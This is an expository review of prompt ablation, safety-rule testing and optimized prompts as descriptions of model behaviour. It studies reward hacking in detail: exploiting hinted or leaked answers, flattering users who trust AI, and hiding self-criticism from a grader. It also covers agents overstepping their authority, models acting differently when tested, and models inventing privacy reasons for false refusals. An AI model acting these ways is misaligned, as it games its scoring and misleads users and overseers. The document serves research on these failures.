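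Generic compression can work well on other material. In *PIS* (2025), a model answered 88.1% of questions about meeting transcripts correctly from the full text. It answered 68.9% correctly when LLMLingua cut the transcripts to about a third of their length, and 87.2% when LLMLingua-2, its successor, did. But losing a few words often harms a transcript less than an instruction, and questions about a transcript's content don't test whether a model still obeys a rule. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* also found that neither compression tools nor standard methods for estimating each token's importance reliably showed what to prune.

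### Deletion leaves a record

Direct rewriting came closest to SkillReducer in that comparison, but it makes a prompt harder to audit than deletion does. After a deletion, every remaining sentence appears word for word in the original, and a file comparison shows everything that was removed. A reviewer can restore any of those passages and measure the effect.

Rewriting the password rule as a general instruction to protect sensitive information leaves no such record, because the general instruction seems to cover the old rule. The rewrite may also have new effects, such as making the target model withhold harmless medical details. If behaviour changes, the reviewer can't tell whether the cause is what the rewrite removed or what it added.

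The compression ratio doesn't show whether useful instructions were lost. *SkillZip Pro* (2026) describes a library with 15 strategies in separate files. When the original SkillZip compressed all the files as one document, only two strategies survived. The newer program stored the repeated rules once and kept all 15, while still shrinking one strategy file from 527 tokens to 160.

Some programs that rewrite text keep a partial record of the original. SkillZip links each requirement it extracts to the passage it came from, and SkillReducer moves text back into the main file in its original wording. SkillReducer could repair its descriptions because it had a list of the deleted clauses. A reviewer who wants a shorter and more fluent prompt can get most of the same benefit by deleting first, testing the result, and testing any later rewording separately.

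### How much of a prompt's examples a model needs

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used ddmin on few-shot examples, the worked examples that show a model how to do a task. The model's task was to turn requests for Python functions into numbered constraints and a logical expression. For example, a request for a function that adds consecutive numbers in a list becomes six constraints, C1 to C6, and an expression that requires all six.

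Alfageeh and colleagues reduced the 1,749-character example text separately for six open models with 8 to 72 billion weights, each at two temperatures (settings for how randomly a model picks its words). They accepted a deletion only if the model's output on two test inquiries matched its output with the full examples, and matched again when they repeated the test. If the repeat differed, they classed the result as unresolved and didn't accept the deletion.

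On average, ddmin removed 65.3% of the characters, with a range from 38.4% for Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% for Llama 3.3 70B, both at temperature zero. Notes explaining how one example related to the next lost the most text, 72.6% of their characters, while labels such as "P1" lost 42.6% and the constraints 45.5%. Models seemed to rely more on the pattern of the answer than on the explanation around it, although these percentages varied widely between runs.

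Two matching runs are weak evidence that a shortened prompt is reliable, since a prompt that works 80% of the time would match twice in a row 64% of the time. When Alfageeh and colleagues ran each final version ten more times, four of the six models reproduced the original constraints every time at temperature zero, and three did so at the higher temperature. The two inquiries contained only four requests in total, so a passage that matters only for rarer kinds of request could easily look inert.

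The shortened examples often worked less well on other models. At temperature zero, 22 of the 30 pairings of one model's examples with another model gave usable output, and their accuracy averaged 78.1%. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens of examples, but other models averaged less than 50% with those examples. The examples shortened for Gemma 2 9B still had about 90 tokens, and other models averaged 96.7% with them. Much of the text that was inert for Llama 3.3 70B was therefore functional for other models.

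## Safety rules that act only in rare or changed conditions

Ablation is especially misleading for safety rules because many of them guard against rare situations. Such a rule can look inert for four reasons, which the table illustrates with the password sentence from the made-up privacy prompt.

| Why the rule looks inert | What happened in the tests | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The situation never came up | No question contained a password | Add questions with passwords |
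| The model behaves well anyway | It holds passwords back without the sentence | Delete the sentence, then retest under pressure and on other models |
| The rule prevents the behaviour | Passwords came up, but the model sent none | Delete the sentence and see whether leaks begin |
| Another rule covers for it | A second sentence also bars login details | Delete both sentences |

The transcripts look much the same in all four cases because none of them reveals a password. This is a problem for methods that judge a rule by signs of use. SAGE, for example, deletes rules that the model doesn't report using, but a prohibition that works may leave nothing to report. Deleting a rule and running the model again can show that the rule alone was preventing the behaviour, but only if the tests include the situation the rule covers. Otherwise, the right label is Cortex's UNMEASURED.

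A model that behaves well without a safety rule may still depend on it slightly. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small open model to use no more authority than a task requires (for instance, not to read unrelated records), with reminders about this in the training prompt. When they removed the security wording after training, the share of runs that succeeded safely stayed at 97.63%, so the wording looks inert by that measure. However, the share in which the model overstepped its authority rose from 0.73% to 0.97%, and it reached 1.46% with a one-line prompt. With 1,648 runs per prompt, those shares are 12, 16 and 24 runs. The rise from 12 to 16 could easily be chance. The rise from 12 to 24 is harder to attribute to chance, though the runs cover only 206 tasks with eight attempts each, and attempts at the same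 task tend to fail together.

### An evolved constitution with no conflict

Kumar and colleagues evolved a constitution of only seven rules, one of them about violence, and it shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. In their simulation, six AI agents share a 6 × 6 grid for 40 turns. Three need 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 of gems to build a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it. Every ten turns an "Overseer" eliminates the agent that has deposited the least, so agents can gain by harming one another. An attack has a 25% chance of eliminating its target, and a theft has a 40% chance of succeeding.

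The search maximized a stability score:

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

where P is the average completion of the two projects, V the share of agents still alive at the end and C the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, up to a maximum of 1. Since the Overseer removes four of the six agents, V can't exceed one third and S can't exceed 0.6. The search ran for 30 iterations with three populations of ten constitutions, and it scored each candidate on just two simulation runs. The winner has these rules, in order of priority:

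1. *Deposit First*: deposit any needed resource immediately.
2. *Survival Focus*: stay above the lowest depositor.
3. *Gather & Deposit*: gather needed resources when carrying none.
4. *Dynamic Targeting*: head for whatever the team lacks most.
5. *Share Resources*: give surplus to nearby teammates, and don't broadcast unless there is a rich cluster to report.
6. *Report Rich Cluster*: broadcast the location of a square with two or more needed resources, and otherwise avoid unnecessary broadcasts.
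7. *Conflict Avoidance*: don't attack or steal unless directly attacked in the same turn.

The evolved constitution averaged 0.556 over ten runs, compared with 0.249 for a human-written one that told agents to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude 4.5 Opus, given a full description of the game, wrote one that scored 0.332. Under the evolved rules, 84.1% of actions were productive, 0.9% were social (messages and gifts) and 0.0% were aggressive. Under the human-written rules, 62.2% of actions were social.

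The difference is large, but the simulation cannot have run exactly as described. The reported 91% completion requires about 273 units, and six agents gathering one unit per turn could collect at most 240 in 40 turns, even if none were eliminated.

Kumar and colleagues score all seven rules together, and their only ablation compares searches with one population and with three, so the effect of each rule is unknown. *Report Rich Cluster* hardly ever applies. The eliminations leave about 180 agent-turns per run, and only 0.9% of those, fewer than two, are social actions. In one run the paper describes, agents made three broadcasts, all about the same square. The useful part of the rule may be its ban on other broadcasts, but *Share Resources* contains the same ban, so deleting it from just one of them might change nothing.

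*Conflict Avoidance* is harder to assess. In *Internal vs. External*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, three of the same researchers used longer runs in the grid world and a slightly expanded version of the seven rules (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026). Without a constitution, attacks or thefts occurred in eight of ten runs, at an average of 2.7 per run. With the evolved rules, there were none in ten runs. These agents therefore don't always behave well unprompted, and something in the constitution probably prevents conflict. It could be *Conflict Avoidance* or the rules that keep agents busy gathering and depositing. In a third condition, agents voted on their own rules. One of those constitutions also ended with seven rules, none of which forbade attacks, and its run had no conflict either. That may be luck, since two of the runs without a constitution were also peaceful.

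The exception for self-defence may be inert, like the branch of the ant program that never runs. Agents act simultaneously, so they can't know whether someone is attacking them in the same turn, and Kumar and colleagues don't list attacks among the things their agents observe. The exception could still matter if it leads agents to expect retaliation or makes them more willing to fight.

### The ablation that would settle it

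Five comparisons with the full constitution would answer most of these questions:

| Change to the constitution | Conditions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete *Report Rich Cluster* | Ordinary | Whether the rare broadcasts help |
| Delete it and the ban in *Share Resources* | Ordinary | Whether limiting messages matters |
| Delete *Conflict Avoidance* | Ordinary | Whether agents start attacking |
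| Delete *Conflict Avoidance* | Provoked | Whether it restrains agents under attack |
| Delete only the self-defence exception | Provoked | Whether the exception causes retaliation |

For the provoked runs, a scripted agent would attack others at set turns. Its attacks would have to fail, because an eliminated agent can't retaliate, and the victims would need a message saying they had been attacked. Retaliation could escalate. Kumar and colleagues mention a discarded constitution called "Aggressive Defender" that led to full conflict and scored 0.05.

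Ten runs per version would be enough to detect a change of 0.01 in the score, if the scores vary as little as they did for the full constitution (a standard deviation of 0.008). But a single attack lowers a run's score by only 0.02. If deleting *Conflict Avoidance* led to one attack in every ten runs, the average would fall by 0.002, and detecting that would take about 250 runs per version. Counting the attacks directly would be better.

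### When the incentives change

A rule can also pass an ablation test and later become harmful. Niranjani and colleagues also compared evolved and deliberated constitutions in a public goods game. Each round, every player receives ten tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by m and divides it equally among the players. In the deliberation condition, the players knew the value of m and proposed and voted on rules every ten rounds. The evolved constitution came from a search at m = 1.5 and then stayed fixed. Its three rules require players to contribute all ten tokens, spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less, and announce that they intend to contribute.

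The table gives the average stability scores from ten runs per setting, along with what each player gets back if everyone contributes everything.

| m | Tokens returned per player | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At m = 0.75, the players would do better keeping their tokens, but the evolved rules still tell them to contribute everything, and the constitution falls from best to worst. At m = 1.5, an ablation would probably have found the contribution rule functional and useful. The comparison slightly disadvantages the evolved rules, since the players wrote new rules for each multiplier and nobody reran the search. Even so, having no rules worked better than using rules designed for other incentives.

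Someone monitoring only the evolved constitution's score would not have noticed the problem. The score divides players' wealth by what full contribution would earn at the same multiplier, so it stayed near 0.47 while the return per round fell by half.

Niranjani and colleagues credit the punishment rule with much of evolution's advantage, but they report a conflict score of zero in every run. In this game, that score is the share of tokens spent on punishment, so agents punished rarely or never. (A few tokens out of roughly 1,800 per run could disappear in rounding.) The threat of punishment may have worked so well that no agent had to carry it out. Or the agents may have just obeyed the instruction to contribute ten tokens, which would make the punishment rule inert. Runs without the rule, ideally with one scripted player who refuses to contribute, would distinguish the two explanations.

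### What zero violations can show

Suppose *n* independent tests produce no violations. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons with samples of more than 30 patients use it for complications they had not yet seen. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies it to AI safety tests.

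| Tests without a violation | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2.7% | 89% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | close to zero |

Showing that violations occur in no more than 0.1% of runs takes about 3,000 runs without a violation. Even within that limit, a service with a million requests a day could have up to a thousand violations daily.

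The rule of three also puts an upper limit on a safety rule's benefit. A safety rule can't prevent more violations than would occur without it, so the tester only has to run the prompt with the rule deleted. If 3,000 such runs produce no violations, the rule prevents at most about one violation per thousand runs in those conditions. Measuring a small benefit takes many more runs. Showing with 80% power that a rule halves the violation rate from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 runs per version.

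The upper limit on the rate of aggression depends on what counts as an independent test. Kumar and colleagues' ten peaceful runs contain about 1,800 actions, which would put the rate below 0.17% per action if the actions were independent. They aren't independent, because one attack can provoke others. If each run counts as a single test, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%, so ten peaceful runs are compatible with conflict in one run out of four. Kaur describes a correction between these extremes, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the size of each group of related tests and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 180 actions per run and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,800 actions are equivalent to about 95 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 3%.

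The formula also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance and knew which violation to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its method bounds the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure not seen before. The bound remains valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop once the bound is low enough. The method could help a prompt reviewer decide whether the tests have covered enough situations to justify deleting anything.

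### Building the rare situation into the tests

A targeted test set makes the rare situation common. A rule's overall effect is

overall effect = frequency of the situation × effect when it occurs

Suppose one request in a thousand contains a password and, as in the length-penalty example, the target model leaks half of those passwords when its instructions lack the password sentence. A tester would need about 6,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. With 20 requests that all contain passwords, the expected number of leaks is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about one in a million.

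Adversarial tests look for inputs that make the model fail. Kaur calculates that one campaign by skilled attackers can provide as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. This assumes that the campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. The whole campaign counts as one test, however many prompts the attackers send. Kaur also recommends a positive control, which here would be a model or prompt known to leak passwords. If the test can't make the control leak, finding no leaks elsewhere is weak evidence that the rule works.

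Testing a model under pressure can show whether its good behaviour is robust. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tests every scenario with a neutral prompt, with an added safety instruction, and with an instruction to call tools proactively. A model that avoids forbidden actions only under the neutral prompt may need the safety rule when another instruction encourages those actions.

Targeted tests measure a rule's effect in the situation it covers, but not how often that situation occurs, which has to be estimated from usage records or guessed. The test cases may also differ from real ones, for example if testers write "my password is" while users paste in configuration files. Kaur points out that, without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean test result can't establish any upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment. Models may also behave differently when they infer that someone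 is testing them.

Small targeted test sets can still be inconclusive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests whether models write grading criteria that a bad answer could exploit. When the prompt included a sentence asking for criteria that reward faithful handling of the evidence, Opus 5's failures fell from 16 to 10 out of 45, but the interval for the change runs from −26.7 points to zero. GPT-5.6-sol's failures fell from 19 to 16, which could easily be chance. Even with failures this common, 45 cases were too few to show whether the sentence helps.

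### Whether to keep untested rules

A tester can only write cases for situations that somebody has thought of, so a long safety prompt will probably always contain rules that no test has triggered. The argument for keeping them is that they can prevent serious failures while doing little harm to ordinary performance. In the example above, the password sentence prevents 500 leaks per million requests. Even if it also lowered ordinary task success by 0.1 percentage points, causing 1,000 more failures per million requests, it would be worth keeping as long as a leak is more than twice as bad as an ordinary failure. A rule that makes no difference with the current model may also prevent failures in the next one.

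The argument against keeping such rules is that extra safety text can itself do harm. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) studies agents that give a false safety reason for not completing a task when a tool has in fact failed. Adding an instruction to "always prioritize user privacy and data security" made these false refusals more common in all four models tested. Nine of the 15 such refusals with the added text involved a tool for fetching medical records, where models cited privacy restrictions that didn't exist. That instruction is broad and applies to every request. A model is probably less likely to misapply a narrow rule, such as one about passwords, but dozens of narrow rules make a prompt harder to review, and a reviewer may overlook two that conflict.

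A rule kept for rare conditions is also useless if it fails when those conditions arise. The self-defence exception might start a fight, and the contribution rule made players lose tokens once the multiplier changed. Developers should therefore keep an untested rule against a serious and plausible harm, but testers should write cases for it before they test rules against milder harms. If the rule works, the developer can put it in an immutable block so that a later search can't delete it for lack of use. If it makes no difference in realistic cases, even after the tester has removed any other rule that might have the same effect, the developer can reasonably consider deleting it.

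To find out whether the untested rules lower performance on ordinary tasks, a tester can remove them all at once and compare success rates. Measuring the effect of a single sentence is impractical, because detecting a loss of 0.1 points from a 90% success rate takes about 1.4 million rollouts per version. If thirty rules together lower the rate by three points, fewer than 2,000 rollouts per version will usually detect it. If removing them all makes no measurable difference, deleting any of them would gain little.

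## Whether the surviving text gives principles a person can audit

When a tester deletes the inert text from a prompt, this ablation supports only the claim that the remaining text is necessary. To read that text as a statement of the target model's principles, a person must also assume that it describes what the model does and that it expresses a principle that will hold in new cases.

Suppose deleting "Rewrite the user's question without names, addresses or dates" from the made-up privacy prompt causes leaks. The sentence is then functional, but the target model might be doing something cruder than the sentence describes, such as removing every capitalized word. If all the names in the tests are capitalized, ablation won't reveal this. A reviewer who trusted the sentence wouldn't expect the model to pass on "i'm maria from leeds" or cut "Python" from a programming question. Even a model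 that does remove names, addresses and dates might let through a patient number, because the sentence lists three kinds of detail but not the reason for removing them.

### Testing what a sentence means to the model

One test is to paraphrase the sentence, for example as "Leave out anything that gives a name, an address or a date." If the behaviour stays within a stated margin, the exact wording probably doesn't matter. If only the original works, its words may act like the filler tokens that Rakotonirina and colleagues found, which a prompt needed even though unrelated tokens worked just as well. Trying several paraphrases helps, since any one may be clumsy.

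A paraphrase can also work because the model reacts to the topic. Any sentence about personal details might make it cautious, whatever the sentence asks for. One test is to reverse the instruction to "Keep all names, addresses and dates". A model that follows the sentence will keep these details. If the model still removes them, it may be reacting only to the topic, or its training may make it resist the reversed rule. Replacing "dates" with "prices" in the original instruction is a milder change that avoids this resistance. If the model follows the new sentence, it will remove prices and stop removing dates.

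The most direct test of whether a prompt describes a model's behaviour is to have a person or another language model read it and predict what the target model will do with new inputs. Kumar and colleagues call their evolved constitution interpretable, and its seven rules are easy to read, but that doesn't show that a reader could predict what the agents do. Readers' accuracy also needs to be compared with how well they predict without the prompt, because people can guess a lot without it. If readers are right about 90 questions in 100 with the prompt and 88 without it, they have learned very little from the prompt.

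Transfer tests measure whether a sentence still works on new tasks and new models. If it works on a new kind of task, that is evidence that it states a principle. If it also works on other models, it probably captures something about the task rather than a quirk of one model. Failure on another model is harder to interpret, because that model may already behave well without the sentence or may follow instructions poorly in general.

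### Three tasks with a flaw in the scoring

The best evidence that optimized prompts describe behaviour comes from Biddulph and Carroll. They studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. They built three tasks with known flaws, so they knew what an accurate description would look like:

- In Hinted MMLU, the model answers multiple-choice exam questions. Half of them contain a hint at a wrong answer, for example in a fake grading script, and on those questions only the hinted answer earns a reward.
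- In Targeted Sycophancy, a user asks about a delusional idea, and notes on past conversations reveal whether the user trusts AI uncritically. The score rewards agreeing with trusting users and giving sensible answers to sceptical ones.
- In Word Chain, the model links two words through common phrases and then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. A language model grades the links after reading the whole response, so admitting a weakness can cost points.

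Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA on these tasks. They also trained the same target model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The trained models have no optimized prompt, but they write out their reasoning before answering. For each response that used the exploit, GPT-5 judged whether the prompt (for GEPA) or the reasoning (for the trained models) described that exploit.

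Among models that used the exploit often, the prompts described it more consistently than the reasoning did on all three tasks. But the optimizer models seemed to avoid suggesting exploits, so three of the four versions of the GEPA search asked them to write down any strategy that raised the score, including exploits. That request made almost no difference to how often prompts described the exploit on Hinted MMLU, but it made a large difference on Word Chain. At exploit rates above 60% on Word Chain, prompts described the exploit in 93% of cases with the request and 32% without it, compared with 1% for the reasoning of the trained models. The 32% comes from a single run, because the search without the request seldom found the exploit on that task.

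The size of the gap also depends on the judge. Two people who labelled 120 items each agreed with the AI judges 88% of the time. When Claude Opus 5 repeated GPT-5's work, it disagreed on 4% of prompts but 18% of reasoning texts, where it is often unclear whether the model is announcing an exploit or just using it. If Opus 5 is right, the figure for the reasoning of the heaviest exploiters on Targeted Sycophancy rises from 45% to about 75%, which is still below the figure for prompts.

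Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits simple enough for a model to use without reasoning in writing. More complicated exploits, such as tricks in programming tasks, often appear in the written reasoning, and the two researchers don't expect prompts to have an advantage there. They also tested only one target model.

### When the model ignores the description

A prompt can describe an exploit that the model rarely uses. On Hinted MMLU, 56 prompts led the model to use the exploit in at most 20% of the possible cases, yet 30 of them described it. On the other two tasks, the corresponding counts were only 2 of 47 and 2 of 39.

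Most of the Hinted MMLU cases used one kind of hint, a fake earlier reply in which the model had already given the wrong answer. The optimized prompts directed the model to repeat that answer, but the user's message included the instruction "Don't anchor on your previous response", and the model didn't reliably put the system prompt first. When Biddulph and Carroll removed that line from the user's message, the average reward for one of the better prompts rose from 0.69 to 0.87. The prompt therefore described the model's behaviour fairly well without that line but poorly with it. A safety rule could be just as unreliable a guide to behaviour if users' messages regularly override it.

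### Deleting the description of the exploit

Biddulph and Carroll also had Gemini 3 Pro remove the parts of each prompt that would cause the exploit. This is a stronger test than ordinary ablation because a reader can predict from the deleted text which behaviour should change. On Word Chain, the share of responses without honest self-criticism fell from 47% to 25%, and the "true reward", a score for what the designers wanted, rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

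For Word Chain, true reward is the average of two parts: the quality of the chain, and whether the response contains honest self-criticism. The reported figures imply that chain quality was about 0.25 before the deletion and 0.23 after it. So the deletion restored a good deal of self-criticism and hardly affected the rest of the task, as the text would lead a reader to expect. (Gemini could also reword what remained, so the change wasn't purely a deletion.)

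In these runs Gemini had a description of the exploit to look for. With only a general definition of reward hacking, it did about as well on the other two tasks, but on Word Chain the share of responses without honest self-criticism fell only to 43%. Gemini left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it didn't have the user messages, which all ask for a critique. A person auditing the prompt without those messages could make the same mistake.

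Sometimes the deletion left fragments that still encouraged the exploit. One prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it copy the script's answer more often. Another included an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The problem was subtler in an earlier version of Word Chain, where the prompt required the model never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long. When the model couldn't do both, it usually used a weak link without saying so.

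Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such instructions look odd or unnecessary. That seems plausible for a short prompt, but less so for one with forty sentences.

An optimized prompt describes, at best, how the model's behaviour should differ from its default, so a person reading it can't learn about behaviour that the search didn't need to change. In the earlier version of Word Chain, for example, the model rarely criticized itself whatever the system prompt contained, so the optimized prompts didn't need to mention the exploit.

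### Shorter prompts as descriptions

To make the prompts easier to read, Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide each one into removable pieces, such as sentences, list items and clauses. In each of 20 steps, Gemini received every version tried so far with its score and proposed five new combinations of pieces to remove. It then wrote out the shortened prompts, smoothing the grammar where necessary, and the target model ran them on 100 validation examples. The method kept the versions on the Pareto frontier of length and reward.

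This method can take 10,000 rollouts per prompt, ten times as many as the GEPA search that produced the prompt. Unlike delta debugging, it doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result. But its proposals can draw on all the earlier results, and it worked better for this purpose than running GEPA with a length penalty.

The table shows the best prompt for each task and hint type, and the shortest version of that prompt that kept at least 90% of its reward on the test set.

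| Task | Characters before | Characters after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU: earlier reply | 1,504 | 646 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Hinted MMLU: grading script | 742 | 208 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Hinted MMLU: metadata | 719 | 370 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Hinted MMLU: someone's opinion | 1,158 | 335 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Hinted MMLU: leaked answer | 631 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Hinted MMLU: black square | 664 | 208 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
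| Targeted Sycophancy | 3,537 | 1,927 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Word Chain | 1,787 | 663 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

These prompts lost 60% of their characters on average, and their average reward fell by 0.05, so some of the removed text was functional. The prompts shrank this much even though the optimizer models already had instructions to prefer shorter text. But on each task, prompts could shrink to less than half their length, keep at least 95% of their reward and describe the exploit as often as before.

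Shortening can also make a prompt a worse description of the model's behavior. Five of the six shortened Hinted MMLU prompts lost the rule to work out the correct answer when a question has no hint. That rule is nearly inert, because the model tries to answer correctly anyway, but it accurately describes what the model does on half the questions. Someone reading the shorter prompt has to guess what happens on those questions.

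The shortened prompt for leaked answers lost something more important, the instruction to use the leaked letter. The original tells the model to look for text claiming to give the correct answer and to use that letter. In the shortened version, if the model finds such text, "your final answer MUST be formatted exactly as" the word "Answer" and a letter. Taken literally, this only sets a format. The reward stayed at 0.85, so the model evidently still picked the leaked letter. GPT-5 apparently still classified this prompt as describing the exploit, since it did so for every Hinted MMLU prompt that kept at least 34% of its length. All the remaining text may be necessary, but it doesn't state the principle of using the leaked letter, so a reader has to supply it.

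### Prompts that work as clues

GEPA's prompts are at least in ordinary English, unlike the gibberish that token search often produces. *Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) explains why the most effective prompt may have little to do with the task. The researchers used predictors so simple that they could test every possible prompt.

In one experiment, predictors were trained on sequences of coin flips, half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The best prompt of at most five flips for making a predictor behave as if it were watching the 70% coin is five heads, rather than the more natural choice of a typical sample with three or four heads.

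An ideal predictor treats the prompt as evidence about which coin it is watching. After *h* heads and *t* tails, the probability that the coin is the 70% one is

w = 1 / (1 + (0.2/0.7)^h × (0.8/0.3)^t)

and the predicted chance of heads on the next flip is 0.2(1 − w) + 0.7w. Each head makes the 70% coin 3.5 times as likely relative to the other, and each tail makes it about 2.7 times less likely. Five heads therefore identify the coin better than any mixture of five flips.

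The table compares this predictor with one that has seen every possible coin equally often and so predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(h + t + 2).

| Prompt | Chance of heads, two coins in training | Chance of heads, all coins in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 69.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 62.9% | 57.1% |
| 5 tails | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| 6 heads, 2 tails | 69.8% | 70.0% |

For the two-coin predictor, the five-heads prompt passes the reversal test because five tails make it predict the 20% coin. But a person who read five heads as a description would expect heads every time and be wrong on about 30% of flips. The prompt also fails to transfer to the predictor trained on all coins, which does best with a prompt that looks roughly like the task. Whether the best prompt is readable therefore depends on the training data, which users of large models rarely know.

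The mismatch is stranger when the goal is a 60% chance of heads, which neither training coin has. If only the next flip matters and the prompt can have 10 to 34 flips, the best prompt is five heads and five tails. This looks like flips of a fair coin, but the two-coin predictor gives a 59.8% chance of heads after it.

Wenliang and colleagues prove that choosing the best prompt for each task maximizes how much the prompts reveal about the desired output to someone who knows how the prompter chooses them, minus the predictor's misinterpretation, which is how far its interpretation departs from that person's. People tend to think about the information and overlook the misinterpretation, because they don't know what the predictor learned to associate with the prompt.

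They found hints of the same thing in language models trained further on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate prompts, and the researchers measured how well each one helped a model predict positive or negative reviews. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prompts for both positive and negative reviews. For Gemma 3, a newer model, nearly all the best prompts matched the intended sentiment. The researchers needed between 1,000 and 2,000 reviews to have even a 50% chance of identifying one of the best prompts, but many prompt searches use about 200 examples. Two searches on small samples could therefore easily produce different prompts, and a reviewer should be cautious about inferring a principle from details that appear in only one of them.

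This theory covers models that continue text, not assistants trained to follow instructions. As Wenliang and colleagues acknowledge, a user can just ask an assistant for a sequence with 70% ones. The theory explains gibberish prompts better than it explains GEPA's prose. But the "logic engine" phrase in Biddulph and Carroll's prompt may be a mild case of the same effect, in which the model infers its situation from the text and acts accordingly.

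### Reading optimized prompts as evidence about models

Two projects from 2026 go further and treat optimized text as an explanation of how models behave. In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) used a variant of GEPA to improve DeepSeek-V3.2's prompts for proving algebra statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and for answering graduate-level science questions. They then tried the same prompts on three other models.

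| Target model and task | Better hand-written prompt | GEPA's first prompt | GEPA's final prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, algebra | 97.2% | 91.7% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, science | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, algebra | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, science | 91.7% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| GLM 5, algebra | 97.2% | 91.7% | 94.4% |
| GLM 5, science | 91.7% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
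| Claude Sonnet 4.6, algebra | 52.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, science | 83.3% | 80.6% | 80.6% |

The final prompts beat the hand-written ones on both DeepSeek tasks and lost to them in three of the six tests on other models. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the search found reasoning habits specific to one model, which they call "local" logic. But every score is a multiple of 1/36, and each of these wins and losses is a difference of one answer. The final prompts also did at least as well as GEPA's first prompts on every model, and better on two of the three models that the search hadn't used, which if anything suggests some transfer.

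Pandey and colleagues also read the prompts to see what had changed. Later versions were about twice as long and contained more advice on how to do the task, such as when to use a particular theorem. The researchers take the extra length to mean that models need detailed prompts to reason well. But they didn't test the prompts with the new text removed, and prompts often keep growing after they stop improving, so the analysis doesn't even show that the text is necessary. They highlight an added procedure for handling false statements, but one of their hand-written prompts has a shorter procedure under the same heading. They describe the work as preliminary.

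### Learning a description that predicts failures

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, build the prediction test into the search. Their "constitution" lists the kinds of change to a prompt that do or don't alter a model's behaviour in a chosen way, such as making it get a maths problem wrong. It is not a set of rules for the model to follow.

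Their system edits many prompts by adding, removing or replacing one concept at a time, and an automatic grader records how the target model responds to each. A language model then drafts the list. A second model call uses the list to predict the results of individual edits, and the system revises the list in response to wrong predictions.

With the final lists, the reader model predicted the results of unseen edits with these accuracies:

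| Task | First draft of the list | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| Making images match their prompts less well | 80–82% | 91–92% |
| Keeping answers under a word limit | 87–97% | 87–97% |
| Causing wrong answers in maths | 55–69% | 67–78% |

Kalibhat and colleagues balanced the examples, so guessing would score about 50%. But they compare the final list with its first draft rather than with no list, so it is unclear how much the reader model learned from the text. On the word-limit task, the reader model may not have needed the list, since anyone would expect a request for a short answer to produce one.

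They also compared their lists with text from TextGrad, a general prompt optimizer, and the TextGrad text gave lower accuracy on all three tasks. For the word-limit task, that text was mostly advice to the reader model on how to make predictions, including to use a template. Such advice may improve predictions without describing the target model, so a reviewer can't rely on accuracy alone.

The lists were more clearly useful for choosing edits to new prompts. Sequences of up to four edits caused GPT-5 to get 13% of maths problems wrong when chosen without a list and 62% when chosen with one. For o4-mini, the figures were 10% and 87%. This is evidence that the lists capture something that holds beyond the original examples, although the maths test had only 30 starting problems. Kalibhat and colleagues caution that the method can't separate a model's weaknesses from those of the grader. That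 matters most for the images, where another AI model did the grading.

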